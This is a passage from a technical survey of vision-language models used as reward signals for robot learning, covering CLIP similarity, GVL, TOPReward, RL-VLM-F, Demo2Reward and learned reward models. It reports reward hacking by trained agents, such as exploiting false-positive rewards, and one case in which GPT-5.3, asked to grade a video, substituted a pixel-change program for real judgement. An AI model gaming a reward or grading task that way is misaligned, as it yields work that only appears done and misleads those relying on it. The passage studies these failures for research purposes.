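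The agent receives a reward of 1 if the goal's probability $p$ exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise, and a reward of 1 ends the episode. If the similarities are 0.25 for the goal and 0.23 and 0.20 for two alternatives, and the temperature is 0.01, then $p$ is 0.88. A background that raised all three similarities by 0.03 would not change $p$. The weakness is that an image that matches none of the sentences can still receive a high probability for one of them, because the probabilities always add up to 1.

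Baumli and colleagues trained agents to find, lift and place objects in a simulated house, and to open apps on an Android phone. Throughout training, the agents' ground-truth reward rose with their CLIP reward, with a steady gap between the two. In the simulated house, increasing the CLIP model from 200 million to 1.4 billion parameters made its rewards more accurate on recorded behaviour and produced better agents. On the phone, the prompt "Screenshot of [app] on Android" worked better than "Open [app]", probably because CLIP learned from captions, which describe what an image shows.

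### Instructions with "not", "then" and several steps

A single image is enough to recognise a kneeling robot. *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) studies tasks in which the agent must follow a list of instructions in order. In Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game, the agent climbs ladders, avoids enemies and collects keys. In Minigrid, it moves through rooms and touches objects in a given order. In Crafter, it has to survive in a two-dimensional world and gather materials until it can mine a diamond.

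The researchers first fine-tuned CLIP on expert play, so this was not a zero-shot test. They then altered matching pairs of recordings and instructions so that the recording no longer fulfilled the instruction. They put "do not" in front of an instruction or played a recording backwards. They also joined two tasks and then swapped the order of the recordings or left one out. The altered pairs still had high similarity, even though training had included similar alterations as examples of mismatches.

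If a robot is told to turn off a machine and then repair it, such a score could reward repairing the machine while it is running, or turning it off without repairing it.

They then trained agents with a similarity reward in addition to the game's own sparse reward. One version scored a single frame and the other a short stretch of play. For comparison, other agents received a bonus for reaching unfamiliar observations, computed by a method called DEIR, or no extra reward at all. The score combines the success rates on all the steps of a task, and higher is better:

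| Extra reward | Montezuma's Revenge | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| Exploration bonus | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Similarity, single frame | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| Similarity, several frames | 0.150 | 19.4 | 10.8 |
| Single-frame similarity and exploration bonus | 0.176 | 17.3 | 10.4 |
| Several-frame similarity and exploration bonus | 0.178 | 30.9 | 11.8 |

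In every game, similarity alone did worse than no extra reward, although the difference in Montezuma's Revenge was small. In Minigrid, it also cancelled much of the benefit of the exploration bonus. The Crafter result is weaker evidence against similarity, because the fixed instructions were also a handicap. For example, they did not cover what to do when a zombie attacked.

In Montezuma's Revenge, maps of the reward showed that agents earned it over large parts of the screen, including for falling off cliffs. In Minigrid, agents also often completed a step without receiving the reward. Minigrid's abstract shapes look nothing like the photographs on which CLIP was trained.

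The reward model for Crafter had looked accurate beforehand. Huang and colleagues report 98% precision on held-out data, meaning that 98% of the pairs it accepted were correct. Their F1 score for the same model, which combines precision with the share of correct pairs accepted, is lower than would be expected from this precision, so the 98% may be too favourable.

Even a true precision of 98% could be misleading, because successes are rare in training. Suppose a reward model labels 97% of successes and 1.5% of failures as successes. On a test with equal numbers of each, its precision is 98%. But if only one moment in a thousand of the agent's early play is a success, about 94% of the rewards it gives are false positives.

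### Why a false reward can be worse than a missing one

Suppose a robot can open a drawer in ten steps, which gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. With a discount factor of 0.95, opening the drawer is worth $0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$. If the reward model misses half of the openings, the expected value falls to 0.30 and learning slows, but opening the drawer is still the best thing to do. If the model instead gives 0.1 per step for holding the gripper in front of a closed drawer, the robot can collect a discounted total of $0.1/(1-0.95) = 2$ by never opening it, so it may learn to do that instead.

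Huang and colleagues tested this in Montezuma's Revenge, using simulated rewards to control the errors exactly. The agents all received an exploration bonus and had to leave through a particular door. The learning score is higher for agents that earn reward sooner.

| Simulated reward for following instructions | Learning score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.550 | 100% |
| Correct | 0.608 | 100% |
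| Small false rewards near each target | 0.183 | 73% |
| Correct places, in any order | 0.051 | 17% |

The first row, which amounts to a reward model that misses every success, did far better than either model with false positives. When order did not matter, the agent kept following the last instruction, "walk left to the door", without collecting the key that opens it. In a separate test, adding small one-off rewards in wrong places did more damage than removing rewards from some of the correct places.

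They also give a theoretical argument, based on a bound that Cheng and colleagues derived in 2021. It treats the extra reward as an estimate $h(s)$ of how much reward the agent can still earn from state $s$. The error that this estimate introduces is at most

$$(1-\beta)\gamma\left(\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\Big[\sum_{t\ge1} (\beta\gamma)^{t-1}\big(V^*(s_t)-h(s_t)\big)\Big] + \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t\ge1} \gamma^{t-1}\big(h(s_t)-\tilde V^*(s_t)\big)\Big]\right).$$

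Here $V^*$ is the highest value the agent could achieve under the game's own reward, $\tilde V^*$ is the highest value with the extra reward included, and a smaller $\beta$ gives the estimate more weight. The first sum covers states that the best policy $\pi^*$ visits, and it grows when $h$ is too low. The second covers states that the agent's policy $\pi$ visits. If $h$ is pessimistic enough everywhere, the second sum cannot be positive. A state that $h$ overvalues can make it positive, and training then draws the agent towards that state, which increases the sum further.

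This is a reason to worry more about false positives, but it does not prove that they always do more harm. False negatives increase the first sum, and Huang and colleagues do not derive a limit on the second sum to compare with the first. They also acknowledge that their tasks may exaggerate the harm because they have very sparse rewards and many steps. A small reward for a partly completed task can help an agent explore.

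### Paying once, and less for what happens often

Their fix, BIMI (Binary Mutual Information), makes the reward more conservative in two ways. First, it replaces the continuous similarity with a one-time reward, given when the similarity passes a threshold $\hat q$. The researchers set this threshold so that about 90% of correct examples pass. This guarantees that most successes are rewarded, but failures can pass too. If one does, the agent can't collect the false reward repeatedly.

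Second, BIMI reduces the payment for instructions that seem to be fulfilled all the time:

$$r(\tau, l) = \max\big(\mathbf 1\{p(l\mid\tau)\ge\hat q\} - p(l),\; 0\big).$$

Here $p(l\mid\tau)$ is the similarity between instruction $l$ and the recent behaviour $\tau$, and $p(l)$ is the share of the time that the previous policy passed the threshold. If the previous policy passed for "climb the ladder" 2% of the time, the next pass earns a reward of 0.98. If it passed 70% of the time, probably because the model also scores other behaviour as climbing, a pass earns only 0.3.

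| Extra reward | Montezuma's Revenge | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIMI, single frame | 0.162 | 37.5 | 8.0 |
| BIMI, several frames | 0.156 | 33.6 | 9.4 |
| BIMI, single frame, and exploration bonus | 0.267 | 57.7 | 11.0 |
| BIMI, several frames, and exploration bonus | 0.279 | 56.2 | 13.1 |

BIMI tripled the single-frame score in Minigrid and raised it by 14% in Montezuma's Revenge. In Crafter it lowered both scores, because an agent there has to eat and drink repeatedly and BIMI gives less reward for anything that happens often. Huang and colleagues report average gains of 67% for the single-frame reward and 22% for the other reward, but these gains are measured against rewards that had made the agents perform worse.

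BIMI removes much of the damage from the similarity reward, but the exploration bonus alone is a harder baseline to beat. Adding BIMI's instruction-based reward to that bonus raised the score by more than half in Montezuma's Revenge, made almost no difference in Minigrid and lowered the score considerably in Crafter.

### Have larger models removed the errors?

Rocamonde and colleagues expected larger and more capable models to overcome most of CLIP's limitations as a reward model. They also warned that a single sentence may not describe a complex task in enough detail, and recommended independent monitoring of agents trained this way. Huang and colleagues studied sequences of events in cartoon worlds rather than single poses in realistic images, and did not vary the size of the model, so their results don't contradict the success with kneeling.

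In *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation*, Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose the right caption for an image from four, some of which stated that an object was absent. Most CLIP models did little better than the 25% expected from guessing, and the best result was 39%. On one set of images, CLIP was right 82% of the time when the correct caption stated what was present and 3% of the time when it stated what was absent.

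Increasing the image encoder from 86 to 632 million parameters did not help, though the model in the kneeling experiment was larger still. Switching to two newer models that also compare embeddings did not help either. Training on millions of captions with negation partly helped, raising accuracy by 28%. For models that answer questions about images, *NegVQA* (2025) found that performance on negation first falls and then rises as the models get larger.

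Kang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Is CLIP ideal?*, argue that more training cannot fix some of these errors, because the problem lies in reducing each image to a single point. Suppose an image shows a red car and a black ball. If CLIP is to place it near both objects and both colours, its embedding should be roughly proportional to

$$(1-\delta)\big(\mathbf i_{\text{car}} + \mathbf i_{\text{ball}}\big) + p\,\mathbf t_{\text{red}} + q\,\mathbf t_{\text{black}},$$

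where $\mathbf i$ and $\mathbf t$ are image and text embeddings and $\delta$, $p$ and $q$ are constants. A black car and a red ball give the same sum. For a robot, an open middle drawer below a closed upper one would get the same embedding as the reverse.

The proof depends on this way of placing images. Kang and colleagues require only that an image score higher for the objects it contains than for others. Many placements satisfy that requirement, and they assume the one with the widest total margin, which makes the embedding a sum. The result therefore shows a strong tension but does not rule out every possible arrangement.

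However, their experiments are consistent with it. CLIP chose the right spatial description about 31% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. When a small network instead received the similarities between every word and every part of the image, accuracy rose to 64%.

Movement causes a different problem, because a robot trained to match "running" with single images can do best by holding whichever pose looks most like running. Luo and colleagues found this when they compared MVR, their multi-camera method, with a version of VLM-RM, adding each to the simulator's own reward for humanoid tasks. The average return for running was 648 with the simulator's reward alone and 15 with image similarity added. The return also fell for climbing stairs and for sliding.

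Results for poses were mixed. The average return rose from 577 to 729 for standing and from 257 to 654 for a simple balancing task, but fell for both sitting tasks. The comparison used ViT-H-14. Rocamonde and colleagues' robot had never learned to kneel with a model of that size, so a larger one might have done better on the poses. A larger model would not solve the problem with running, because even perfect scoring of single images would reward the robot for holding the best pose. MVR, which scores videos, improved on the simulator's reward alone.

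Other recent work also reports unreliable rewards. In *VLM-AR3L* (2026), CLIP-based rewards were noisy and unstable in Minecraft, even after the model was trained further on videos of the game. *MARVL* (2026) compared images of five robot tasks with the five matching instructions and found that correct pairs scored barely higher than incorrect ones. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) describes similarity rewards as often very noisy and poorly aligned with the intended task. It reports more success from asking a vision-language model which of two images is closer to the goal and training a reward model on the answers.

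The main advantage of similarity scoring is now its speed. *Reward-Zero* (2026) took 18 cases of a robot making progress, from six episodes, and tested whether the score rose. CLIP's score rose in 13 cases. The score from a small vision-language model that first described the image in words rose in 12, a difference too small to mean much. But CLIP took about 5 milliseconds per image and the other model about 2 seconds. CLIP could therefore score every step during training, while the slower model could have scored only one step in every 25 to 50.

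## Asking a vision-language model how far a task has got

A VLM that writes text, unlike CLIP, processes the images and the instruction together, so it can answer questions about them, such as whether the drawer is open. Researchers have turned such answers into rewards in three ways. GVL asks the model to write a percentage for each frame of a video. TOPReward uses the probability of the word "True" after a statement that the robot has completed the task. RL-VLM-F asks the model which of two images is closer to the goal. None of the three trains the VLM itself.

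### Why GVL shuffles the frames

*Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners* (Ma, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) introduced Generative Value Learning (GVL). GVL reduces a robot video to 30 frames and gives them all to a VLM with a description of the task. Most experiments used Gemini-1.5-Pro. For each frame, the model writes a short description and then a completion percentage.

When Ma and colleagues showed the model a video's frames in order, it tended to write steadily rising percentages whether or not the robot was succeeding, and it often ignored the instruction. They suspect that VLMs learn to do this in training, where video frames always come in order. The model can guess that later frames are closer to completion without using the pictures. GVL prevents this by shuffling the frames, so the model has to work out from each picture how far the task has got.

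GVL shows the first frame separately from the shuffled frames and labels it as 0% complete. If every frame were shuffled, the set might not show which end of the video is the start, because a video of a drawer opening looks like a drawer closing when played backwards.

### Value-order correlation

To test GVL on hundreds of tasks without training a policy for each, Ma and colleagues introduced *value-order correlation*, or VOC. It is the rank correlation between a model's scores for the frames of a video and the true order of those frames. If a video has $n$ frames and no two scores are equal,

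$$\mathrm{VOC} = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between frame $i$'s position in time and the rank of its score. A value of 1 means that the scores rise from each frame to the next, and −1 means that they always fall.

Suppose a model gives the five frames of a successful drawer-opening video scores of 0, 20, 60, 40 and 100. The ranks are 1, 2, 4, 3 and 5, so two frames are off by one place each. The squared rank differences add up to 2, so VOC is $1 - 12/120 = 0.9$. The table compares this model with one that ignores the pictures and raises its score by 25 per frame. In the second video, the robot pulls the drawer partly open and then pushes it shut again.

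| Video | Scores based on | Scores for the five frames | VOC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer opened | The pictures | 0, 20, 60, 40, 100 | 0.9 |
| Drawer opened | Elapsed time | 0, 25, 50, 75, 100 | 1.0 |
| Drawer pushed shut again | The pictures | 0, 30, 60, 40, 10 | 0.3 |
| Drawer pushed shut again | Elapsed time | 0, 25, 50, 75, 100 | 1.0 |

Researchers usually compute VOC only on successful videos, because those are the only ones where the scores can be expected to keep rising. On the successful video, the model that ignores the pictures has the highest VOC. Its uselessness shows only on the failed video, where a good model should have a low VOC. VOC also doesn't depend on the size of the scores. If the robot opens the drawer steadily and stops halfway, correct scores of 0, 12, 25, 37 and 50 have a VOC of 1.

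### GVL's results

Ma and colleagues computed GVL's VOC on 20 videos from each of 50 robot datasets. The average for RT-1, a large set of demonstrations, was 0.74. When they asked the model about each frame separately, so that it could not compare frames, the average on a subset of RT-1 was −0.08.

RoboNet, which contains undirected exploration, had an average VOC of −0.85, and the researchers suggest using VOC to find poor data. It is uncertain whether the low score reflects poor data, because the same dataset averaged 0.24 with GPT-4o as the VLM. Much of the difference between the two models came from how often they refused to answer or used the wrong format, both of which were scored as a VOC of −1.

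On 250 harder tasks for a two-armed robot, such as folding a dress, the median VOC was only 0.12. Adding one shuffled example with the correct percentages to the prompt raised it to 0.37. Examples from other tasks and videos of people doing the same task also helped.

GVL can also detect success by classifying a video as successful only if its VOC is above 0.5. On six simulated tasks, this was right 71% of the time, or 75% with an example in the prompt, compared with 62% when the researchers asked the VLM directly whether the robot had succeeded. When the frames weren't shuffled, successes and failures had similar VOCs, so no threshold could separate them.

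On a real robot, Ma and colleagues used the change in GVL's score to weight the steps of human demonstrations, much as VIP's reward did in the towel-folding experiment. Each policy had ten attempts at each of seven tasks. The weights improved results on four tasks, made no difference on one and worsened results on two. Successful attempts at opening a drawer fell from 6 to 4, and the score for removing gears fell from 7 to 4.67. These two tasks had the lowest VOC, 0.09 and 0.19, because the overhead camera did not show progress clearly. A low VOC on good demonstrations is therefore a useful warning that the weights may not help, though a high VOC proves little.

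### What a high correlation can hide

*ProgressFlip* (2026) reports both VOC and measures of how well a model detects failures. On real-robot videos, TimeRewarder, which learns from elapsed time, had a VOC of 0.998 but scored 49.2 on one of the failure measures, where chance is 50. ProgressFlip's own model had almost the same VOC, 0.999, but scored 69.8. Liu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *RoboValue*, found similar gaps on a benchmark of 35 tasks. Models that tracked forward progress well could still respond poorly when the robot undid its work, and some scores rose even when a video played backwards.

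Newer evaluations try to detect such models. *A Vision-Language-Action-Critic Model for Robotic Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2025) repeats the test with each video reversed, which should make the scores fall. *Beyond Monotonic Progress* (2026) keeps VOC for clean successes but adds separate measures for failures and for attempts in which the robot makes a mistake and tries again.

A stronger VLM can find a different shortcut. In an example from *D&A* (2026), GPT-5.3 had to score a robot video against the opposite of the correct instruction, "unfold the shirt". It wrote a short program that measured how much the pixels changed between consecutive frames and used the result as the reward. A robot trained on this reward would learn to keep moving.

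### Reading the probability of "True"

GVL requires a model that can keep track of 30 shuffled images and write a sensible number for each. Small open models often cannot. Chen, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *TOPReward*, suspected that these models understood the videos but were bad at producing numbers. Their method shows the VLM the video up to time $t$, in the normal order, followed by a statement that the robot in it completes the task. The prompt asks whether the statement is true and breaks off where the answer should begin. The reward is the log-probability that the next word is "True":

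$$r_t = \log p(\text{True} \mid \text{video up to } t,\ \text{instruction}).$$

The reward is the natural log of the probability the model assigns to "True", so the model does not have to write anything. If that probability is 0.01 when the gripper touches the handle and 0.5 when the drawer is open, the reward rises from −4.6 to −0.7. The method repeats the calculation for longer and longer portions of the video to get a progress curve.

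Chen and colleagues first tried measuring the probability of the whole instruction, but this worked less well. They suggest that an apple anywhere in the video makes the word "apple" likely, whether or not the robot has peeled it. They chose "True" as the answer word because its probability differed most between successful and failed attempts.

For their graphs and for VOC, they rescale each video's rewards so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest 1. This makes the curves easier to read but hides failures. If the probability of "True" rises from 0.1% to 0.2% during a failed attempt, the rescaled score still ends at 1. Only the raw reward can be compared across videos or used while the robot is still moving.

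The table gives the average VOC on 33 robot datasets. Qwen3-VL and Molmo2 are open models.

| VLM | GVL | TOPReward |
|---|---|---|
| Molmo2-8B | −0.02 | 0.53 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.22 | 0.87 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 0.57 | 0.43 |

TOPReward raised the VOC of Qwen3-VL-8B from 0.32 to 0.94 on the researchers' own benchmark of 497 videos of successful attempts at 113 tasks. That score is competitive with that of a reward model trained on robot data.

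With Gemini, however, TOPReward did worse than GVL, and much worse than it did with a small open model. Chen and colleagues think this is partly due to the *chat template*, the hidden formatting that marks where the user's message ends and the model's reply begins. Google's interface always adds one, while the open models could continue text without it. When they added a template to the open models, average VOC on three sets of videos fell from 0.95 to 0.50 for Qwen3-VL-8B and from 0.65 to 0.52 for Molmo2-8B. This supports their explanation, but the size of the drop varied a lot between the models, and only Google could test Gemini without a template.

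Because TOPReward shows the frames in order, its high VOC could come from the order alone, a problem that GVL's shuffling was meant to prevent. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that VOC can't rule this out, so they also paired successful videos with instructions from other tasks. The average reward at the end of the video was −1.68 with the right instruction and −5.04 with a wrong one, equivalent to probabilities of about 19% and 0.6%. The score therefore depends on the instruction as well as on the length of the video. However, detecting a wrong instruction is easier than detecting that a robot has dropped what it was carrying.

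TOPReward also tests whether its method can separate 150 successful attempts from 129 failures. It combines two scores. One measures how much more likely "True" becomes relative to "False" between the start and end of the video, and the other compares "Yes" with "No" as the answer to a direct question about the whole video. With Qwen3-VL-8B, a randomly chosen success outscored a randomly chosen failure 94% of the time, compared with 73% for GVL's VOC with the same model.

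The final experiment used TOPReward to weight the steps in 50 demonstrations of each of six tasks on a real robot arm. Each step's weight was $e^{0.2\Delta}$, capped at 2, where $\Delta$ is the change in reward. A rise of 2 gives a weight of 1.5 and a fall of 2 gives 0.67, so the adjustment is mild. Performance improved on all six tasks. The score for putting a doll in a box rose from 7 to 10 out of 10, and the score for putting a pen in a cup rose from 5.67 to 6.33. As in the experiments that weighted demonstrations with VIP or GVL, the robot did not practise the tasks to increase its reward.

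### Asking which of two images is better

*RL-VLM-F* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) trains policies from scratch on a VLM's judgements. While the robot practises, the method picks random pairs of images from the robot's experience and asks the VLM which one better achieves the goal. The VLM first describes and compares the images. A second prompt then gives it that analysis and asks it to choose the first image, the second or neither. The method discards pairs when the VLM answers "neither".

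The remaining answers train a small network $r$ that gives each image a reward. It assumes that the VLM prefers image 1 to image 0 with probability

$$P(1 \succ 0) = \frac{e^{r(1)}}{e^{r(0)} + e^{r(1)}},$$

a formula known as the Bradley–Terry model. Training adjusts $r$ to make the VLM's actual answers as probable as possible. The method then recalculates the rewards for all the robot's stored experience, and the robot goes on practising with them. Since the VLM only has to label a sample of pairs and the small network scores every step, a slow VLM is less of a problem.

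Under this formula, the VLM's answers don't have to be very accurate. Suppose the VLM prefers an open drawer to a half-open one in 60% of comparisons. The fitted difference in reward is then $\ln(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$, which is small but in the right direction. But if the VLM gets a comparison wrong most of the time, the network learns the wrong preference.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on seven simulated tasks, including opening a drawer, folding a cloth and carrying a glass of water. They used GPT-4V for the cloth task and Gemini-Pro for the other six. The method outperformed the other methods they tested for getting a reward from a sentence and images. Policies trained on CLIP's similarity score solved only the easiest task, balancing a pole. On six of the seven tasks, the method's policies did at least as well as policies trained on comparisons made using the ground-truth reward.

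They did better on one of those six, which involves sweeping a cube into a hole. The researchers suspect a flaw in the simulator's hand-written reward, which gives the robot credit for grasping the cube even though pushing it is enough.

Asking the same VLM for a score between 0 and 1 worked less well on every task than asking it to compare two images. In the drawer task, the scores were probably zero so often that the network learned to predict zero everywhere. Comparisons avoid this problem because the VLM can still judge which of two failed attempts is closer to success. The VLM was most accurate when the two images showed very different amounts of progress, and it chose correctly more often than incorrectly on all seven tasks. The learned rewards were still noisy, with many dips along the way to success.

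For the drawer, cube and football tasks, the researchers made the robot invisible in the images. This made the images easier for the VLM to compare and meant that a robot could not gain reward by matching the final position of its arm. On a real robot, this would require inpainting. The method also compares single images, which cannot show movement. A successor, *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback without Reward Modeling* (2025), compares sequences of three frames instead and trains the policy directly on the preferences.

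### A nut that never reaches the peg

The simplest question to ask a VLM is whether the robot has finished. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3-VL-8B this at every step while a simulated robot practised Assemble-Nut, a task that involves picking up a nut and placing it on a peg. The robot's only reward was 1 whenever the VLM judged the task complete. The predicted reward rose steadily during training, but true success stayed at zero throughout the experiment, which used five random seeds. The VLM often reported success while the robot was still picking up the nut, and the policy learned to produce more of those moments.

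On recorded demonstrations of the task, the VLM recognised success in only 0.6% of the clips in which the task was complete. It wrongly reported success in 5.3% of the clips that ended before the nut was on the peg, so it was about nine times as likely to reward an unfinished attempt as a finished one.

### Using demonstrations to rewrite the prompt

Gumbsch and colleagues' remedy, Demo2Reward, improves the wording of the VLM's instruction before the robot starts practising, without changing the VLM itself. In simulation it needs three demonstrations, with each moment labelled to show whether the task is complete. The method cuts each demonstration off after the first frame, after the second, and so on, to produce many clips.

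A second VLM, the *meta-critic*, then receives the current instruction, a labelled demonstration, the error rates and five clips that the first VLM misjudged. It explains what is wrong with the instruction and writes a new one. The method tests the new instruction on all the clips and keeps it if it improves

$$\text{true negative rate} + 0.01 \times \text{true positive rate}.$$

The true negative rate is the share of unfinished clips that the VLM correctly rejects, and the true positive rate is the share of finished clips that it accepts. Because the true positive rate has a small weight, false positives lower the score much more than missed successes do. If an instruction led the VLM to accept every finished clip but also 2% of the unfinished ones, it would score 0.99. An instruction that led the VLM to reject everything would score 1.00, close to the maximum of 1.01, and the search rarely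 recovers once it finds such an instruction. The researchers therefore run ten searches of 100 steps, using meta-critics of two sizes, and keep the best result.

The rewritten instructions are more specific. For example, the one for putting a can in a container requires the can to be resting in a compartment, with the gripper no longer touching it and the arm not moving. The table shows the percentage of unfinished and finished clips that the VLM classified as successful with the original and rewritten instructions.

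| Task | Unfinished, before | Unfinished, after | Finished, before | Finished, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put a can in a container | 26.1 | 0 | 100 | 68.8 |
| Assemble-Nut | 5.3 | 0 | 0.6 | 14.9 |
| Pull a box with a stick | 0 | 0 | 0 | 41.3 |
| Fit a square nut on a peg | 1.4 | 0 | 33.3 | 6.7 |

The zeros somewhat overstate how well the instruction works, because the search chose it using the same clips. The clips also come from demonstrations, which contain no beginner's mistakes.

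Policies trained with the rewritten instructions still did better. The robot received a reward only at the end of each attempt. On four simulated tasks, including Assemble-Nut, rewriting raised success rates by up to 40%. On one of the four, pushing a mug under a coffee machine, the policy did nearly as well as one trained on the ground-truth reward. GVL, run on a larger version of the same VLM, occasionally solved some of the tasks but did much worse than Demo2Reward. A real robot also had to put a lid on a pot. After about 100 attempts, its success rate was 20% higher with the rewritten instruction than with the original, and about the same as with a hand-written success check.

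On two of the simulated tasks, policies got worse when the researchers let the VLM judge explain its reasoning, showed it the full video instead of five frames, or added a demonstration to the prompt. A larger VLM did no better.

Some of the rewritten instructions describe the task incorrectly. One calls a blue stick red, and another, for closing a box, requires the robot to lift it off the table. Policies trained with different rewritten instructions for the same task still reached similar success rates. The instructions describe what this VLM treats as success in these scenes, and Gumbsch and colleagues warn that the instructions may stop working if the visual conditions change.

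### Accepting only a confident "yes"

In *VLAW*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026) use a simpler correction. Their robot policy practises partly inside a video model that predicts the results of its actions, then learns by imitating the attempts that a VLM judges successful. For the VLM, they fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-4B on labelled attempts by the real robot, but found that its direct yes-or-no answers overestimated success. They therefore accept an attempt only if the probability of "yes" is above 0.8.

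They compared the two rules on 40 attempts that they had labelled by hand, 22 successes and 18 failures:

| | Successes accepted | Successes rejected | Failures accepted | Failures rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 15 | 7 | 8 | 10 |
| Probability of "yes" above 0.8 | 10 | 12 | 2 | 16 |

The threshold raises the number of correct judgements only from 25 to 26. It mainly replaces false positives with missed successes, which is better when the policy imitates everything the VLM accepts. Each round of training generates 500 imagined attempts per task. If they split in the same proportions as the 40, the VLM would accept 288 attempts with the direct answer, including 100 failures, and 150 with the threshold, including 25 failures. The lost successes are easy to replace because the video model can always generate more attempts.

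Forty attempts are too few to measure the improvement precisely. With 2 false positives among 18 failures, the true false-positive rate could plausibly be from about 1% to 35%. The 0.8 threshold is also specific to this fine-tuned model and its prompt. In TOPReward's test, the probability of "True" for successful videos was typically about 19%, so the same threshold would have rejected most of them.

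After two rounds of training, the policy's average success rate on five real-world tasks, such as stacking blocks and scooping nuts, rose from 46% to 87%. Imitating only the successful real attempts, without the video model, raised it to 75%. Guo and colleagues tested how the amount of imagined data and the real attempts affected the result, but they did not test the effect of the threshold, so how much the threshold contributed to the gain is unknown.

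## Training reward models on robot successes and failures

Guo and colleagues fine-tuned their VLM on labelled attempts by the same robot it later evaluated. A reward model for many robots and tasks needs examples of failure from many scenes, but most public robot datasets consist almost entirely of successful demonstrations. A model trained only on successes could give every attempt a high score and rarely be wrong on its training data. RoboReward and Robometer, two reward models from 2026, deal with this shortage in different ways. Both start from Qwen3-VL, the VLM that Demo2Reward used without further training.

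### Making failures from successful videos

Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) built *RoboReward* from Open X-Embodiment, a collection of about a million demonstrations on 22 types of robot. They took up to 1,200 videos from each of its datasets and gave them all the highest score. They then made examples of failure from these videos in two ways, without filming anything new.

*Counterfactual relabelling* keeps the video and changes the instruction. A VLM describes the video in detail, and a language model then writes other instructions that the robot in the video fulfils only partly or not at all. For example, if the robot puts a pepper in a pot on the stove, the video shows partial progress on "place pepper in the shelf", because the robot moved the pepper, and complete failure on "clean the pot on the stove".

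*Negative clipping* keeps the instruction and cuts the video off at an early, middle or late point. In both cases, a VLM discards examples whose score does not fit this rubric:

| Score | Final state |
|---|---|
| 1 | No change that matters for the goal |
| 2 | A small change towards the goal, but not enough |
| 3 | Good progress, but a major requirement or several requirements are unmet |
| 4 | Nearly complete, with one minor requirement unmet |
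| 5 | All requirements met |

Under the rubric, the score depends only on how the attempt ends. A robot that knocks over a glass while opening a drawer can still get a 5 if the instruction mentions only the drawer.

Lee and colleagues chose five levels of progress after an experiment in simulation. They trained reward models to predict success or failure, progress on a continuous scale, or progress from 1 to 5, and then trained policies on each. Both kinds of progress reward worked nearly as well as the ground-truth reward, while the learned success-or-failure reward did considerably worse. People can also label progress more consistently with five levels than on a continuous scale.

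The training data also include real failures from RoboArena, a project in which people test robot policies in many places and score each attempt from 0 to 100. After converting these scores to the five levels, Lee and colleagues had 45,072 training examples. They fine-tuned the 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL to predict the score from the instruction and the whole video.

Changing the instruction can teach the model to check the video against the task the robot was given. But a relabelled video still shows a robot competently completing some task, and a clipped video just stops early. Neither shows failures such as a gripper slipping off a handle or a robot trying the same failed grasp five times.

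### Comparing whole attempts

Failed attempts are difficult to label frame by frame. If a robot pulls a drawer halfway open, loses its grip and then waves its arm about, somebody has to decide how much progress each frame shows. Judging that a successful attempt was better is much easier. *ROBOMETER* (Liang, Korkmaz et al., 2026) uses such comparisons to train a reward model on failed attempts that have no progress labels. Its dataset has more than a million videos of people and of 21 types of robot, including many failures.

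During training, Robometer receives an instruction and two videos of eight frames each. It minimises the sum of three losses:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{prog}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{succ}}.$$

The *progress loss* applies to the frames of the first video. In a demonstration, frame $t$ of $T$ has the usual time-based label, $t/T$. The model divides the scale from 0 to 1 into ten bins and predicts a probability for each. The loss is the cross-entropy between this prediction and the label. The progress score is the average of the bin centres, weighted by the predicted probabilities.

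The *preference loss* concerns the pair. If $q$ is the model's probability that the first video fulfils the instruction better, then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}} = \begin{cases} -\log q & \text{if the first video is better,} \\ -\log(1-q) & \text{if the second is better.} \end{cases}$$

The *success loss* trains the model to predict 1 for the last frame of a demonstration and 0 for every earlier frame, with extra weight on the rarer label. Operators often keep recording after the task is done, so Liang and colleagues examined ten recordings from each source to find where the task ended.

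The pairs come from three kinds of comparison:

- **Different outcomes.** Both videos show the same task, but one is a demonstration and the other a failure, or a person has given them different progress scores.
- **Different tasks.** The model gets the instruction for one of the two videos. The other video loses the comparison, and its progress label is 0.
- **Rewound video.** A clip from a demonstration wins against a version of itself that runs partly or entirely backwards. If the original frames have progress labels of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the rewound version might have 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4.

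Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) introduced rewinding in *ReWiND*. They trained a reward model on a small set of demonstrations and used it to teach robots variations of tasks without collecting new demonstrations. Rewound frames add examples of falling progress but, like TimeRewarder's reversed videos, they imitate real mistakes poorly. In *FIERCE*, Tan, Tu and colleagues (2026) use rewound videos and videos paired with the wrong instruction for comparisons, but do not count them as verified physical failures.

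Robometer predicts preferences and progress with separate output layers on top of a shared network. The loss doesn't directly require the better video to have a higher progress score, so learning from preferences can improve the progress scores only through the shared network. RL-VLM-F instead trains the reward itself on comparisons.

After training, the model needs only one video. It scores each frame using the instruction and the frames so far, so it can reward a robot during an attempt, whereas RoboReward scores a finished attempt.

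### Tests on recorded videos

RoboRewardBench, the test set that Lee and colleagues built, contains 2,831 videos of tasks absent from RoboReward's training data. A person checked every score. The researchers tested 22 models and measured the average difference between the predicted and correct scores. These are some of the results, with the errors on the RoboArena videos shown separately:

| Model | Overall error | Error on RoboArena |
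|---|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B | 0.665 | 0.768 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.691 | 0.862 |
| GPT-5 | 0.811 | 1.028 |
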